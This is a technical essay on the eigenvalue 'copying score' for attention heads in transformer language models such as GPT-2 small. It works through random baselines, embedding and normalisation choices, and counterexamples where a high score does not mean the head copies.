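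The missing measurement, how the scores change during training, would take little compute, since scoring a whole model takes seconds. TransformerLens gives access to versions of GPT-2 small with 600 saved checkpoints each, and to small models of one to four layers with about 200 each. If the scores rose before the model began to repeat earlier text, that would support reading the score as a measure of copying. A rise long afterwards would count against that reading.

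### Significance and size

With a width of about 0.02, nearly any structure that training leaves in a head will be statistically significant. An earlier example added 1 to every diagonal entry of a Gaussian matrix. Allowing any amount in place of 1 shows how much copying a given score implies. The core matrix is then a mixture of pure copying and noise:

$$C = a\sqrt N\, I + G ,$$

where $G$ is an $N \times N$ real Ginibre matrix and $a$ sets the strength of the copying. For an input of length 1, the copied part of the output has squared length $a^2N$, and the random part has squared length of about $N$. The copied share is therefore

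$$q = \frac{a^2}{1 + a^2}.$$

The eigenvalues fill a disk of radius $\sqrt N$ centred on $a\sqrt N$, and the trace averages $aN^{3/2}$. To get the sum of the absolute values, one needs the average distance from the origin to a point in the shifted disk. In units of the disk's radius, this is about $\frac23 + \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{a^4}{32}$ for $a$ up to 1. Dividing gives

$$s \approx \frac{a}{\frac23 + \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{a^4}{32}} .$$

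The table converts some scores into copied shares for $N = 64$. (For the last row $a$ is greater than 1, and the average distance is about $a + \frac{1}{8a}$.)

| Copying score | Widths from zero | Copied share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.35 | 15 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 21 | 12% |
| 0.615 | 26 | 19% |
| 0.88 | 38 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 41 | 71% |

A score of 0.1 is overwhelming evidence against Gaussian weights, yet in this mixture copying accounts for less than half a percent of the output. The score rises steeply with the copied share at first and then flattens, going only from 0.88 to 0.95 as the share rises from half to nearly three quarters. In the character-level model, the top head's score of 0.615 is less than twice 0.35, but under these assumptions its copied share is about three times the share at 0.35.

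These shares are illustrations and can't be inferred from a real head's score, because a real head need not consist of uniform copying plus noise. For example, a head with 43 eigenvalues equal to 1 and 21 equal to −1 has no noise. It copies some combinations of tokens perfectly and reverses the rest, but it scores 0.34, about the same as a head that is 94% noise.

Bhargav and Gu measured the size of the effect more directly. They applied the OV weights of their model's first layer to vectors from the residual stream and plotted each coordinate of the output against the same coordinate of the input. The points lay close to a straight line through zero, with a slope between 2.1 and 2.5 and an $R^2$ of 0.83. The slope measures how strongly the layer amplifies its input, and the $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the output that this amplification explains. With random vectors, the average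 $R^2$ fell to about 0.6, so the layer copies residual-stream vectors better than random ones. The copying score depends only on the weights, so it can't reflect this difference.

### Where should the cut-off go?

No standard cut-off exists, and researchers have chosen theirs in different ways. Elhage and colleagues looked at a histogram and compared it with what they saw in the matrices. The character-level study looked for a gap between the top head and the rest. Sun and colleagues took the 32 highest-ranked of 1,024 heads. Taking a fixed number is convenient for an experiment that disrupts the chosen heads, but it would also yield 32 "copying heads" in a model with random weights.

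Looking for a gap has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on the other heads' scores. In the one-layer model, where most heads copy, a search for one outlier would probably have failed. The second-ranked head in the character-level model scored 0.35, which would have made it the outlier in a model whose other heads scored near zero.

A cut-off meant only to exclude chance should come from a random baseline, with a correction for the number of heads. For GPT-2 small and Gaussian weights, 0.1 is strict enough, because a set of 144 random heads would rarely contain one that scores so high. But a count of heads above 0.1 would mostly measure how many heads training has changed. A claim that copying is a head's main activity needs a much higher cut-off. The table suggests that even 0.5 is too low, because in the mixture of copying and noise, copying makes up half the output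 only when the score reaches 0.88.

It would be better to publish every head's score and width, with some measure of how much the model relies on that head. A count gives all heads equal weight, even though some matter more than others. When Bhargav and Gu replaced the outputs of the eight middle-layer heads with their averages, the model's mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, yet those heads make up a third of any count for that model.

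### Heads in one model are not independent samples

For a test against random weights, it is reasonable to treat the 144 heads of GPT-2 small as 144 observations, because the sign of each score is then independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The calculation for 10 positive heads out of 12 is therefore sound.

Measuring how common copying is in trained models is difficult because heads in the same model learn together and divide up the work. Elhage and colleagues warn that a head may have zero weight for a token only because another head already attends to it. In the indirect-object model, one head adds both names and the other subtracts the wrong one, so neither head's role makes sense without the other. In Bhargav and Gu's model, the first layer overshoots the answer and the last layer corrects it. If training had made the first layer more accurate, the last layer's scores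 might well have been different.

A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the cost. If the scores of any two heads in the same model have correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average across models, $n$ heads from one model are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent heads. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for copying scores. If it were 0.1, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would be worth about nine.

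Adding more heads from the same model hardly helps, since the formula never exceeds $1/\rho$ however large $n$ gets. It helps to add models that were trained independently, but many of the small models that researchers use for this kind of work were not. The TransformerLens models with the same number of layers started from the same initial weights and were trained on their data in the same order. Nearly all the models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* were also trained on the same tokens in the same order. The versions of GPT-2 small with saved checkpoints are more suitable because they were trained from five different random seeds. Scoring all five would show how much the number of high-scoring heads varies when only the seed changes.

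## How does the score depend on the embedding and unembedding?

Some published scores use the bare OV matrix and others use the full circuit, and the same head can score +1 on one and −1 on the other. A positive eigenvalue of the bare matrix means the head reads some direction of the residual stream and writes it back with the same sign. A positive eigenvalue of the full circuit means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The first implies the second only if the embedding and unembedding represent tokens in compatible ways.

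Consider an invented head whose bare OV matrix is the identity, so that it writes exactly what it reads. Its bare score is 1. Its full circuit is $W_U W_E$, which has nothing to do with the head. With two tokens, suppose that product swaps them:

$$W_U W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Attending to either token raises the other token's logit. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the full score is 0. If the product is instead the negative of the identity, attending to either token lowers that token's own logit, and the full score is −1.

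The swap is somewhat realistic. A model with no layers makes all its predictions with $W_U W_E$, so training pushes this product towards bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues found that the product still helps predict the next token in larger models, for pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", and they warn against expecting $W_U$ to be the inverse of $W_E$. If the product links "Barack" to "Obama" in this way, a head with an identity OV matrix that attends to "Barack" could raise the logit of "Obama" more than that of "Barack".

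Computing the score from the OV circuit alone makes most sense when the residual vectors themselves are of interest. For example, Bhargav and Gu study a number-sequence model that has no vocabulary. The OV circuits of its last-layer heads look like negative identity matrices, which they interpret as each head adding the negative of the vector it attends to. In a language model, a claim that a head copies words needs the full circuit, including the embedding and unembedding.

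### Tied and untied embeddings

With $J = W_E W_U$, the core matrix of the full circuit is

$$C = W_V\, J\, W_O .$$

Replacing $J$ with the identity gives the core of the bare matrix. The bare score is therefore the full score the head would have if the model's embeddings and unembeddings matched and used every direction of the residual stream equally.

Many models come closer to this than others because their embeddings are tied, which means that $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$. GPT-2 small has tied embeddings, while the Pythia models learn two separate matrices. Tying makes $J = W_E W_E^\top$, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It also rules out the two invented cases above, because each diagonal entry of $W_U W_E$ is then the squared length of a token's embedding, which is positive unless the embedding is zero.

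If the bare OV matrix is symmetric too, and $J$ is invertible, the bare matrix and the full circuit have the same number of positive eigenvalues and the same number of negative ones. This is Sylvester's law of inertia. Nothing in training makes OV matrices symmetric, though, and without symmetry tying guarantees very little. Here is an invented head in a model with tied embeddings:

$$W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_E = W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 12 \\ -8 & -16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

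The bare matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its score is +1, but the full circuit has eigenvalues −4 and −8, so its score is −1. The sign changes because the second token's embedding is four times as long as the first's. This factor of four applies twice to the second token's diagonal entry, once through the embedding and once through the unembedding, which changes the entry from −1 to −16. The first token's diagonal entry remains 4.

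### The comparison in GPT-2 small

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* plots the full scores of GPT-2 small's 144 heads against their bare scores. Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, describes the two as "highly (but not perfectly!) correlated" and says he isn't sure what to conclude from this or what explains the "weird outlier heads".

The notebook doesn't give a correlation coefficient, and its text doesn't name the outliers. Its two heat maps have the same title, so someone who sees only one can't tell which matrix it describes.

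A high correlation between the full and bare scores does not mean that they agree. If every head's full score were half its bare score, the correlation would be perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 would select different heads depending on which score was used. GPT-2 small is also a favourable case because its embedding and unembedding are tied. The two scores could differ much more in a model with untied embeddings, so the notebook's result does not justify substituting the bare score in other models.

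### Centring the unembedding

The full score is also flawed, because it can change when no prediction does. The eigenvalues of $M$ depend on the logits themselves, not just on the differences between them, which determine the predictions.

Start with a head on two tokens whose full circuit is the identity, with a score of 1. Now subtract 3 from both logits whenever the head attends to token 1. The circuit becomes

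$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −2 and 1 and a score of $-1/3$. The head looks like a mild suppressor, yet the model's output probabilities are exactly what they were.

The same thing can happen in a trained model. Adding one vector $a$ to every row of $W_U$ changes all the logits at a position by the same amount, $a \cdot x$, where $x$ is the final residual vector. This leaves the loss unchanged, so when the embeddings are untied, the training data can't determine the average row of $W_U$, which depends instead on the starting weights and the optimiser. But it changes the full circuit of every head by the matrix $\mathbf{1}\,(a^\top W_O W_V W_E)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

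Centring the unembedding removes this ambiguity. It subtracts the average row of $W_U$ from every row, which has the same effect as subtracting from each column of $M$ its own mean. In the example, the original circuit and the altered one both become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and 0 and a score of 1.

This also does something to the input side. Let $e_t$ and $u_t$ be the embedding and unembedding vectors of token $t$, with means $\bar e$ and $\bar u$ over the vocabulary. After centring,

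$$J = \sum_t e_t\,(u_t - \bar u)^\top = \sum_t (e_t - \bar e)(u_t - \bar u)^\top .$$

The second equality holds because the centred unembedding vectors sum to zero, so subtracting $\bar e$ from every embedding does not change $J$. Up to a factor of the vocabulary size, $J$ is now the covariance between embeddings and unembeddings, and anything that all tokens have in common no longer affects the score.

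In a model with tied embeddings, one can still centre a copy of $W_U$ after training and leave $W_E$ unchanged. The choice of mean is a convention. A mean weighted by how often each token occurs in text would remove the ambiguity just as well, but would generally give different eigenvalues.

By default, TransformerLens applies a different operation with a similar name. It centres all the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the coordinates of each vector they write average to zero. This removes the mean over the stream's 768 coordinates, not over the vocabulary, and doesn't fix the problem with the logits.

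### Folding in layer normalisation

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before every read from the residual stream. This subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gains are linear, so one can merge them into the next weight matrix, which is called folding. The gains before an attention layer go into $W_V$ and the query and key weights, and those before the unembedding go into $W_U$.

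Folding leaves the model's predictions alone but changes the matrices that people score. The bare score is particularly exposed because folding multiplies the bare matrix on one side only. Suppose the head from the tied example had gains of 1 and 5 on its two input coordinates. Its bare matrix would change from

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 15 \\ -2 & -5 \end{pmatrix},$$

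and its bare score from +1 to −0.16. The folded matrix is the better one to score, since the model never applies $W_V$ to the stream without the gains. In GPT-2, folding also breaks the exact tie between the embeddings, because only $W_U$ absorbs the final gains.

The score doesn't include the learned biases. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a bias on its value vectors adds the same vector at every position, whatever the head attends to. The final bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and this amount can be large. In TransformerLens, it adds 7.03 to the logit of the comma and subtracts 3.84 from the logits of some rare tokens. It also adds about 1.3 more to " John" than to " Mary", which makes " John" 3.7 times as likely if all else is equal. The copying score measures only the changes a head makes on top of these fixed amounts.

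We can't fold division by the standard deviation into the weights, because the divisor differs between vectors. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. The division's effect on the copying score depends on where it happens. The division before the unembedding multiplies all the logits at a destination by the same positive number, which cancels out of $s$.

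The division applied to the head's input does not cancel. Each attended token has its own divisor, so the division multiplies the columns of $M$ by different positive numbers. For example, a head with the circuit $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ scores 0. If the second token's vector has three times the standard deviation of the first's, the second column shrinks to a third relative to the first. The score becomes $0.5$ because the positive diagonal entry is now larger in magnitude than the negative one, although neither has changed sign.

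The tied example shows how much this can do. If the two embeddings are rescaled to the same length before the head reads them, $W_E$ becomes the identity while $W_U$ keeps its factor of 4. The circuit is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -8 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has a trace of zero. So this one head scores +1 on the bare matrix, −1 on the raw full circuit and 0 on the full circuit with normalised embeddings.

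If the residual stream holds no position information, the divisor for the first attention layer depends only on the token, so one can apply the normalisation to every column of $W_E$ in advance. Elhage and colleagues did this when they listed the largest entries of their one-layer models. In later layers the divisor depends on everything earlier components have written at that position, so no fixed matrix can include it exactly.

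Li's treatment of query–key matrices is a good example of how to state these choices. Li folded in the gains and removed the mean over coordinates on both sides for models with layer normalisation, but skipped the mean removal for Llama-3-8B, whose normalisation doesn't subtract a mean. Li then checked the processed matrices by rebuilding the models' attention scores from them. In models with learned position vectors, the rebuilt scores matched the originals to within $10^{-4}$. The equivalent check for an OV circuit would be to compare a column of $M$ with what the head actually adds to the logits when it attends to the corresponding token.

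### The effective embedding

Using the full circuit assumes that a head reads $W_E$. This is a poor description of what most heads in GPT-2 small read, seemingly because the model's embeddings are tied, which makes $W_U W_E$ symmetric. If the stream contained only the embedding, "Barack" would raise the logit of "Obama" by exactly as much as "Obama" raises that of "Barack", and most tokens would strongly predict their own repetition. The model has to undo this to predict well.

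In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer appears to supply the token information that later layers use. *Copy Suppression* cites earlier work on this model in which the layer's output was often more important than the token embedding where a circuit depended on a token's identity. It also reports a direct test on 3,000 documents. Deleting each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output slightly reduced the average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

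The paper accordingly replaces $W_E$ with an effective embedding, the output of the first MLP when the first attention layer contributes nothing. This output depends only on the token, so it still gives one column per token. The MLP is not linear, so one can't fold it into $W_V$ and has to pass every token through it once. For GPT-2 small, the result is a table of $768 \times 50{,}257$ numbers, about 150 megabytes in single precision. The rest of the calculation is the same as before:

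```
1.  for each token t:
        E_eff[:, t] = output of the first MLP for W_E[:, t]
2.  U_c = W_U minus its average row
3.  J   = E_eff · U_c            # d_model × d_model, once per model
4.  for each head after the first layer:
        C = W_V · J · W_O        # core matrix
```

Heads in the first layer run before the first MLP, so for them the raw $W_E$ is the right input.

Papers differ on what it means to pass the embedding through the first MLP. *Copy Suppression* uses only the MLP's output. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) describes its input in the same words, but its formula adds the MLP's output to the embedding. It reports that this input "gives better results" than the raw embedding and uses it to list the ten tokens that each of three heads promoted most for a given token. One head mapped objects to their categories, and another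 tended to copy. Adding the embedding gives the core matrix an extra term, $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is the core of the raw full circuit. The choice of definition therefore matters most for heads whose raw score is far from zero.

The effective embedding weakens the link between bare and full scores. In an extreme case, the stream has four coordinates, the effective embeddings of two tokens use only the first two, and the unembedding reads only the last two. A head that copies the first pair into the second copies tokens perfectly, so its full circuit is the identity and scores 1. But the eigenvalues of its bare core $W_V W_O$ are all zero, because the head reads nothing from the coordinates it writes to, so the bare score is undefined.

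This may be partly true of real models even before the first MLP. Elhage and colleagues looked for the main directions in their models' embeddings and unembeddings, and found that some were used by both and others by only one. A head that has to map embedding directions to different unembedding directions can have a low bare score and still copy tokens, which might account for some of the notebook's outliers. Rescoring GPT-2 small with the effective embedding would be an easy way to check.

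The token-only circuit also omits position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so a head's output depends partly on the attended token's position. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) separates the token and positional parts for a toy model with a single head, which attends most to the largest tokens. The positional part of its OV circuit varied far less than the token part. It varied even less than the direct path from embedding to unembedding, whose values were about 20 times smaller than the typical differences in the token part. This justifies ignoring position in this toy model. The positional part also has no eigenvalues, because it maps positions to tokens and so its inputs and outputs are different lists.

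### Heads in the middle of the model

On the output side, the full circuit also assumes that the head acts directly on the logits through the unembedding. Most heads in GPT-2 small have little direct effect of this kind. *Copy Suppression* measured how much the loss rose after removing a head's direct effect on the logits but keeping its effects through later layers. The average rise was below 0.05 for all but one of the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8, and above 0.05 for ten of the twelve heads in layer 10. For about three quarters of the model's 144 heads, the full score therefore describes a path through which the heads have little effect.

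The full score of an early head still correctly describes what the head would do to the logits by that route. But a score of 0.6 is weaker evidence of how the model uses a head in layer 3 than of how it uses one in layer 10.

The effective embedding also becomes a worse approximation of a head's input with depth. By layer 10, the residual stream at each position contains the output of ten layers, but the effective embedding covers only the first MLP. *Copy Suppression* tested a closer approximation, the context-free residual state, which is the stream just before the head when each position can attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text. It tested both approximations on the keys of one head in layer 10, for tokens that received an average attention of 0.21. Replacing the keys' real input with its component along the effective embedding changed the attention by a median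 of −0.09. With the context-free state, the median change was −0.06.

A copying score could use the same states, with their columns replacing $W_E$, but it would then need a separate $J$ for every layer. The remaining error of −0.06 suggests that even this input would miss part of what the head reads, although keys and values may depend on different information.

For a head whose output is used mainly by later heads, it may be better to replace the unembedding $W_U$. The matching score for induction heads uses a later head's keys instead. The bare score requires no choice of endpoints, but it weights all directions equally, including those that no earlier component writes and no later one reads.

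### Which tokens should count?

Tokens that almost never occur can make up a large part of the score, because all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary count equally in the trace of $M$. These rare tokens include stray control characters and oddities such as " RandomRedditor", which were among the tokens with the lowest fixed bias in the TransformerLens notebook. Their bias is nearly 11 lower than the comma's, so the bias alone makes the comma about 50,000 times as likely as one of these tokens.

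One remedy is to weight each token by its frequency $p_t$ in text. The core matrix becomes

$$C = W_V \Big(\sum_t p_t\, e_t u_t^\top\Big) W_O ,$$

and its trace is the average effect of a token on its own logit when one draws the token from real text. (With centring, both means should use the same weights.) The drawback is that a few very common words such as "the" and "of" then dominate, and a head that copies names could look inactive.

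Another remedy is to keep only the tokens relevant to a particular question. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) does this by scoring a head only on keywords. It takes the residual stream after the first MLP at the last token of a prompt, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and unembeds the result. The score is the percentage of keywords that appear among the five highest logits. If the keyword is instead the number after the last one in the prompt, the score measures whether the head counts upwards rather than copying. Because the residual stream comes from a real prompt, it can also contain information that the first attention layer moved from other tokens, which the effective embedding excludes.

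The eigenvalue score can be restricted to a set of tokens by keeping only their rows and columns of $M$. The choice of tokens can change the score a lot, as the "he" and "she" head from the first section shows. Over all three of its tokens, the head scores $3/5$. Over "he" and "she" alone, the circuit is $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, which has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so the score is 1. Over "the" alone, the score is −1.

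Small token sets also make extreme scores easy to get by chance. With a centred unembedding, a set of $k$ tokens has at most $k - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues. Two tokens leave at most one, so every head scores +1 or −1 (or has no score), as in the rank-one example. The names of the twelve months leave eleven, and the Gaussian baseline has a width of about 0.14, compared with 0.024 for the whole vocabulary, so a score of 0.25 over the months would be unremarkable.

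### How trained embeddings widen the random baseline

The same effect can occur with the full vocabulary if the embeddings use only a few directions. Elhage and colleagues found that in their wider models, the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions. The Gaussian baseline for the full circuit instead assumed random embeddings, which make $J$ nearly a multiple of the identity.

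Suppose instead that $J$ has $r$ equal singular values and that the rest are zero. It then factors as $J = XY^\top$, up to scale, where $X$ and $Y$ each have $r$ perpendicular columns of length 1, and the core matrix is

$$C = (W_V X)(Y^\top W_O).$$

If $W_V$ and $W_O$ are Gaussian, these two factors are Gaussian matrices of sizes $d_{\text{head}} \times r$ and $r \times d_{\text{head}}$. Their product is the core of a random bare matrix in a stream of $r$ dimensions, so the earlier formula gives the width with $r$ in place of $d_{\text{model}}$. If $r$ is less than $d_{\text{head}}$, only $r$ eigenvalues are nonzero, and $r$ and $d_{\text{head}}$ swap places in the formula.

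| Directions in $J$ | Width at $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.024 |
| 256 | 0.025 |
| 128 | 0.026 |
| 64 | 0.031 |
| 32 | 0.053 |
| 16 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 0.19 |

Removing five sixths of the embeddings' directions barely changes the width. It starts to grow quickly only when fewer directions remain than the head has dimensions. Moderate concentration of the kind Elhage and colleagues describe therefore has little effect on the width by itself.

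A single dominant direction on top of an even spread is more of a problem, and an uncentred vocabulary can easily supply one. Suppose the embeddings are tied and share a common component, the mean $\bar e$, that accounts for a tenth of their average squared length, while the other nine tenths spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Along the mean, $J$ is then about

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9/768}{0.9/768} \approx 86$$

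times as large as in any other direction. For random $W_V$ and $W_O$, the standard deviation of the trace is proportional to the Frobenius norm of $J$, which this one direction multiplies by 3.3. The sum of the absolute eigenvalues rises by only several percent, because just a few of the 64 eigenvalues feel the change. The baseline therefore widens from 0.024 to roughly 0.07, and a raw score of 0.1, which looked like four standard deviations, is less than one and a half.

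Centring the unembedding removes the mean from $J$, and the width returns to 0.024. In this example, centring therefore makes the score about three times as sensitive. Other dominant directions may remain after centring, such as one that separates common tokens from rare ones. The safest baseline is the matched-spectrum baseline for the full circuit, computed with the same $J$ that produced the score, including any centring, weighting or effective embedding.

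### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a copying score should state:

- whether it describes the bare matrix or the full circuit, and which formula produced it;
- for a full circuit, what stands in for the embedding: $W_E$, the first MLP's output, the sum of the two, or a later state of the stream;
- whether the model ties its embeddings;
- whether $W_U$ is centred, and over which tokens and with what weights;
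- whether the weights include the layer-normalisation gains, and whether the input vectors were rescaled to a common size;
- which tokens count, if not the whole vocabulary;
- the width of a random baseline built from the same matrices;
- the head's layer and, for a full circuit, how much of the head's effect reaches the logits directly.

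## Does a high score show that a head copies?

Elhage and colleagues regard a high score as strong evidence of copying because high scores are unlikely to arise by chance and were consistent with what they found by inspecting the matrices. The score also has the same sign as the matrix's trace, so a head with a positive score raises the attended token's own logit on average over the vocabulary.

Each of these arguments is incomplete. Ruling out chance shows that the directions a head reads and writes line up, but something other than copying could cause this. An average over 50,257 tokens can be positive even if most of the tokens lower their own logits. The inspection by hand covered only a few small models. Elhage and colleagues also warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to. They attribute this to eigenvectors that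 are not perpendicular to one another, and conclude that a high score is evidence of copying "on average" but not proof.

### A head that scores 1 and lowers the token it attends to

Two tokens are enough for an example. Take an invented head with the full OV circuit

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and the copying score is 1, the highest possible. But the first column shows that attending to token 1 lowers its logit by 1 and raises the logit of token 2 by 2, so the odds of token 1 against token 2 fall by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. Attending to token 2 also favours token 2, so the head promotes token 2 whichever of the two tokens it attends to.

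Centring the unembedding doesn't help. It gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & -3.5 \\ 1.5 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The score is still 1, and attending to token 1 still costs it 3 logits relative to token 2.

A head's attention weights sum to one, so it always attends to something. One could therefore defend the score by comparing attending to token 1 with attending to token 2, instead of with writing nothing. By that standard the head does copy, because token 1's centred logit falls by 1.5 when the head attends to token 1 and by 3.5 when it attends to token 2.

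With three tokens, this defence fails too:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 3 & -1 \\ 3 & -5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0, so the score is again 1. Every row and column sums to zero, so subtracting row or column means changes nothing. The first row shows that token 1's logit falls by 1 when the head attends to token 1 or token 3, and rises by 2 when it attends to token 2. Token 1's logit is therefore never higher when the head attends to token 1 than when it attends to another token.

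### Why positive eigenvalues allow this

The two-token matrix has eigenvectors $(3, -2)$, with eigenvalue 1, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 2. They point in nearly the same direction, only 11 degrees apart. Token 1 by itself is the vector $(1, 0)$, and writing it in terms of the eigenvectors takes a large amount of each:

$$(1, 0) = (3, -2) - 2\,(1, -1).$$

The two parts on the right nearly cancel. The head leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, which gives $(3, -2) - 4\,(1, -1) = (-1, 2)$. Neither part changes sign, but the second is now larger than the first, so the first coordinate becomes negative.

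The same calculation works for any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors. Token $t$'s effect on its own logit is

$$M_{tt} = \sum_i p_{ti}\,\lambda_i, \qquad \sum_i p_{ti} = 1 .$$

If the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the weights $p_{ti}$ are squares and can't be negative. $M_{tt}$ is then an ordinary weighted average of the eigenvalues, so if no eigenvalue is negative, no token can lower its own logit. In a non-normal matrix, the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular, and the weights still sum to one but some can be negative. For token 1 in the example, the weights are 3 and −2 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so $M_{11} = 3 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = -1$ and the token lowers its own logit.

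Eigenvalues describe what happens when a matrix acts on its own output many times. Starting from token 2, the example matrix gives vectors of length 5, 13.5 and 30.4. The growth factors are 5, 2.7 and 2.3, approaching the larger eigenvalue, 2. But a head acts only once on the token it attends to. The full OV circuit maps that token to logits, which don't go back into the same head.

Eigenvalues can mislead even for matrices that do act in sequence. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) studied attention matrices, which hold the weights $A_{ij}$ and mix information between positions in each layer. Li averaged the heads in each layer, multiplied the averages and measured how much of the difference between positions survived. In GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, between $10^7$ and $10^{11}$ times as much survived as the eigenvalues predicted.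 With shuffled attention weights, the prediction was off by a factor of only 5 for GPT-2, but by a factor of more than ten million in the opposite direction for Llama-3-8B. Attention matrices control where information moves, not what a head writes, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to the copying score.

### How to check for the problem

Two standard numbers measure how far a matrix is from having perpendicular eigenvectors. One is the eigenvector condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors scaled to length 1. It equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and grows without limit as they become parallel. For the two-token head it is $5 + \sqrt{26} \approx 10.1$.

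The other is Henrici's departure from normality, which compares the eigenvalues with the size of the matrix:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\|M\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|M\|_F}.$$

The departure from normality is 0 for a normal matrix and never exceeds 1. For the two-token head, $\|M\|_F^2 = 30$ and the squared eigenvalues sum to 5, so the departure is $\sqrt{(30 - 5)/30} \approx 0.91$.

The departure, like the copying score, should be compared with a random baseline. For the bare OV matrix of a head with GPT-2 small's dimensions and Gaussian weights, the eigenvalue law derived earlier gives a departure of about 0.98, so 0.91 would be somewhat low for such a head. The baseline is high because a random head writes almost at right angles to what it reads, which makes its eigenvalues small compared with its norm.

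Both checks must use the large matrix, because the swap to the core matrix doesn't preserve the eigenvectors or the norm. Li recommends keeping all the directions that the head reads or writes, at most $2d_{\text{head}}$ of them. For a head in GPT-2 small, that leaves a $128 \times 128$ matrix with the same departure as the original. The norm alone is even easier. If $M = AB$ with $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$, then

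$$\|M\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\big((A^\top A)(B B^\top)\big),$$

which needs only two $64 \times 64$ matrices.

Li calculated both numbers for query–key matrices, but there seem to be no published values for OV circuits, so it is unclear how often trained heads resemble the counterexamples. Even a large value would show only that tokens could lower their own logits despite positive eigenvalues. Finding out whether any do requires checking the tokens themselves.

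### The diagonal and the top outputs

The most direct check is to count how many diagonal entries of $M$ are positive. Each entry is the product of one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, so computing the whole diagonal for a GPT-2 small head takes about 3.2 million multiplications. The entries sum to the trace, so their average has the same sign as the score. The count adds information because it distinguishes a head that raises every token a little from one that raises a few tokens a lot and lowers the rest.

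A stricter test measures how often a token is its own top output. A looser version counts tokens that are among their own $k$ most promoted outputs, which allows for near-duplicates such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. Both need whole columns of $M$, but a random sample of tokens is enough to estimate the proportion.

The table applies these measures to four invented heads, all with centred unembeddings. The third head raises the logit of "the" whichever token it attends to, and raises it twice as much when it attends to "the". The fourth head acts on three tokens arranged in a circle. Before centring, attending to a token raises that token's logit by 1, raises the next token's logit by 0.9 and lowers the remaining token's logit by 0.9.

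| Invented head | Copying score | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that are their own top output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token counterexample | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Three-token counterexample | 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Always promotes "the" | 1 | 1 of 50,257 | 1 of 50,257 |
| Every token promotes itself | 0.54 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The third head gets the maximum score without copying anything in a useful sense. Its matrix is $u v^\top$, where $u$ is 1 for "the" and 0 elsewhere, minus its mean, and $v$ is 2 for "the" and 1 elsewhere. The only nonzero eigenvalue is $u \cdot v$, which is just under 1, so the head scores +1. Yet attending to any of the other 50,256 tokens very slightly lowers that token's own centred logit. A matched-spectrum baseline would also give reason to doubt this score, because half of random rank-one heads score +1.

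Conversely, a middling score doesn't rule out copying. In the fourth head, every token promotes itself more than it promotes any other token, but the circular part of the matrix adds imaginary parts to the eigenvalues and lowers the score to 0.54.

The top-output test is hard to pass by accident in a large vocabulary. A head that ignores what it attends to has the same top output every time, so it can pass the test for at most one of the 50,257 tokens. But the test counts rare and common tokens equally, and a head can fail it by ranking a closely related token above the attended one. Elhage and colleagues didn't regard any of these measures as a fully robust definition of a head that mainly copies.

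### Measuring copying from behaviour

One can also test whether a head copies by running the model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures how much a head's output raises the logits of the tokens it attends to on test sequences, averaged over ten examples. The paper calls this a copying score, but it is a different quantity from $s$, so "behavioural score" is a clearer name.

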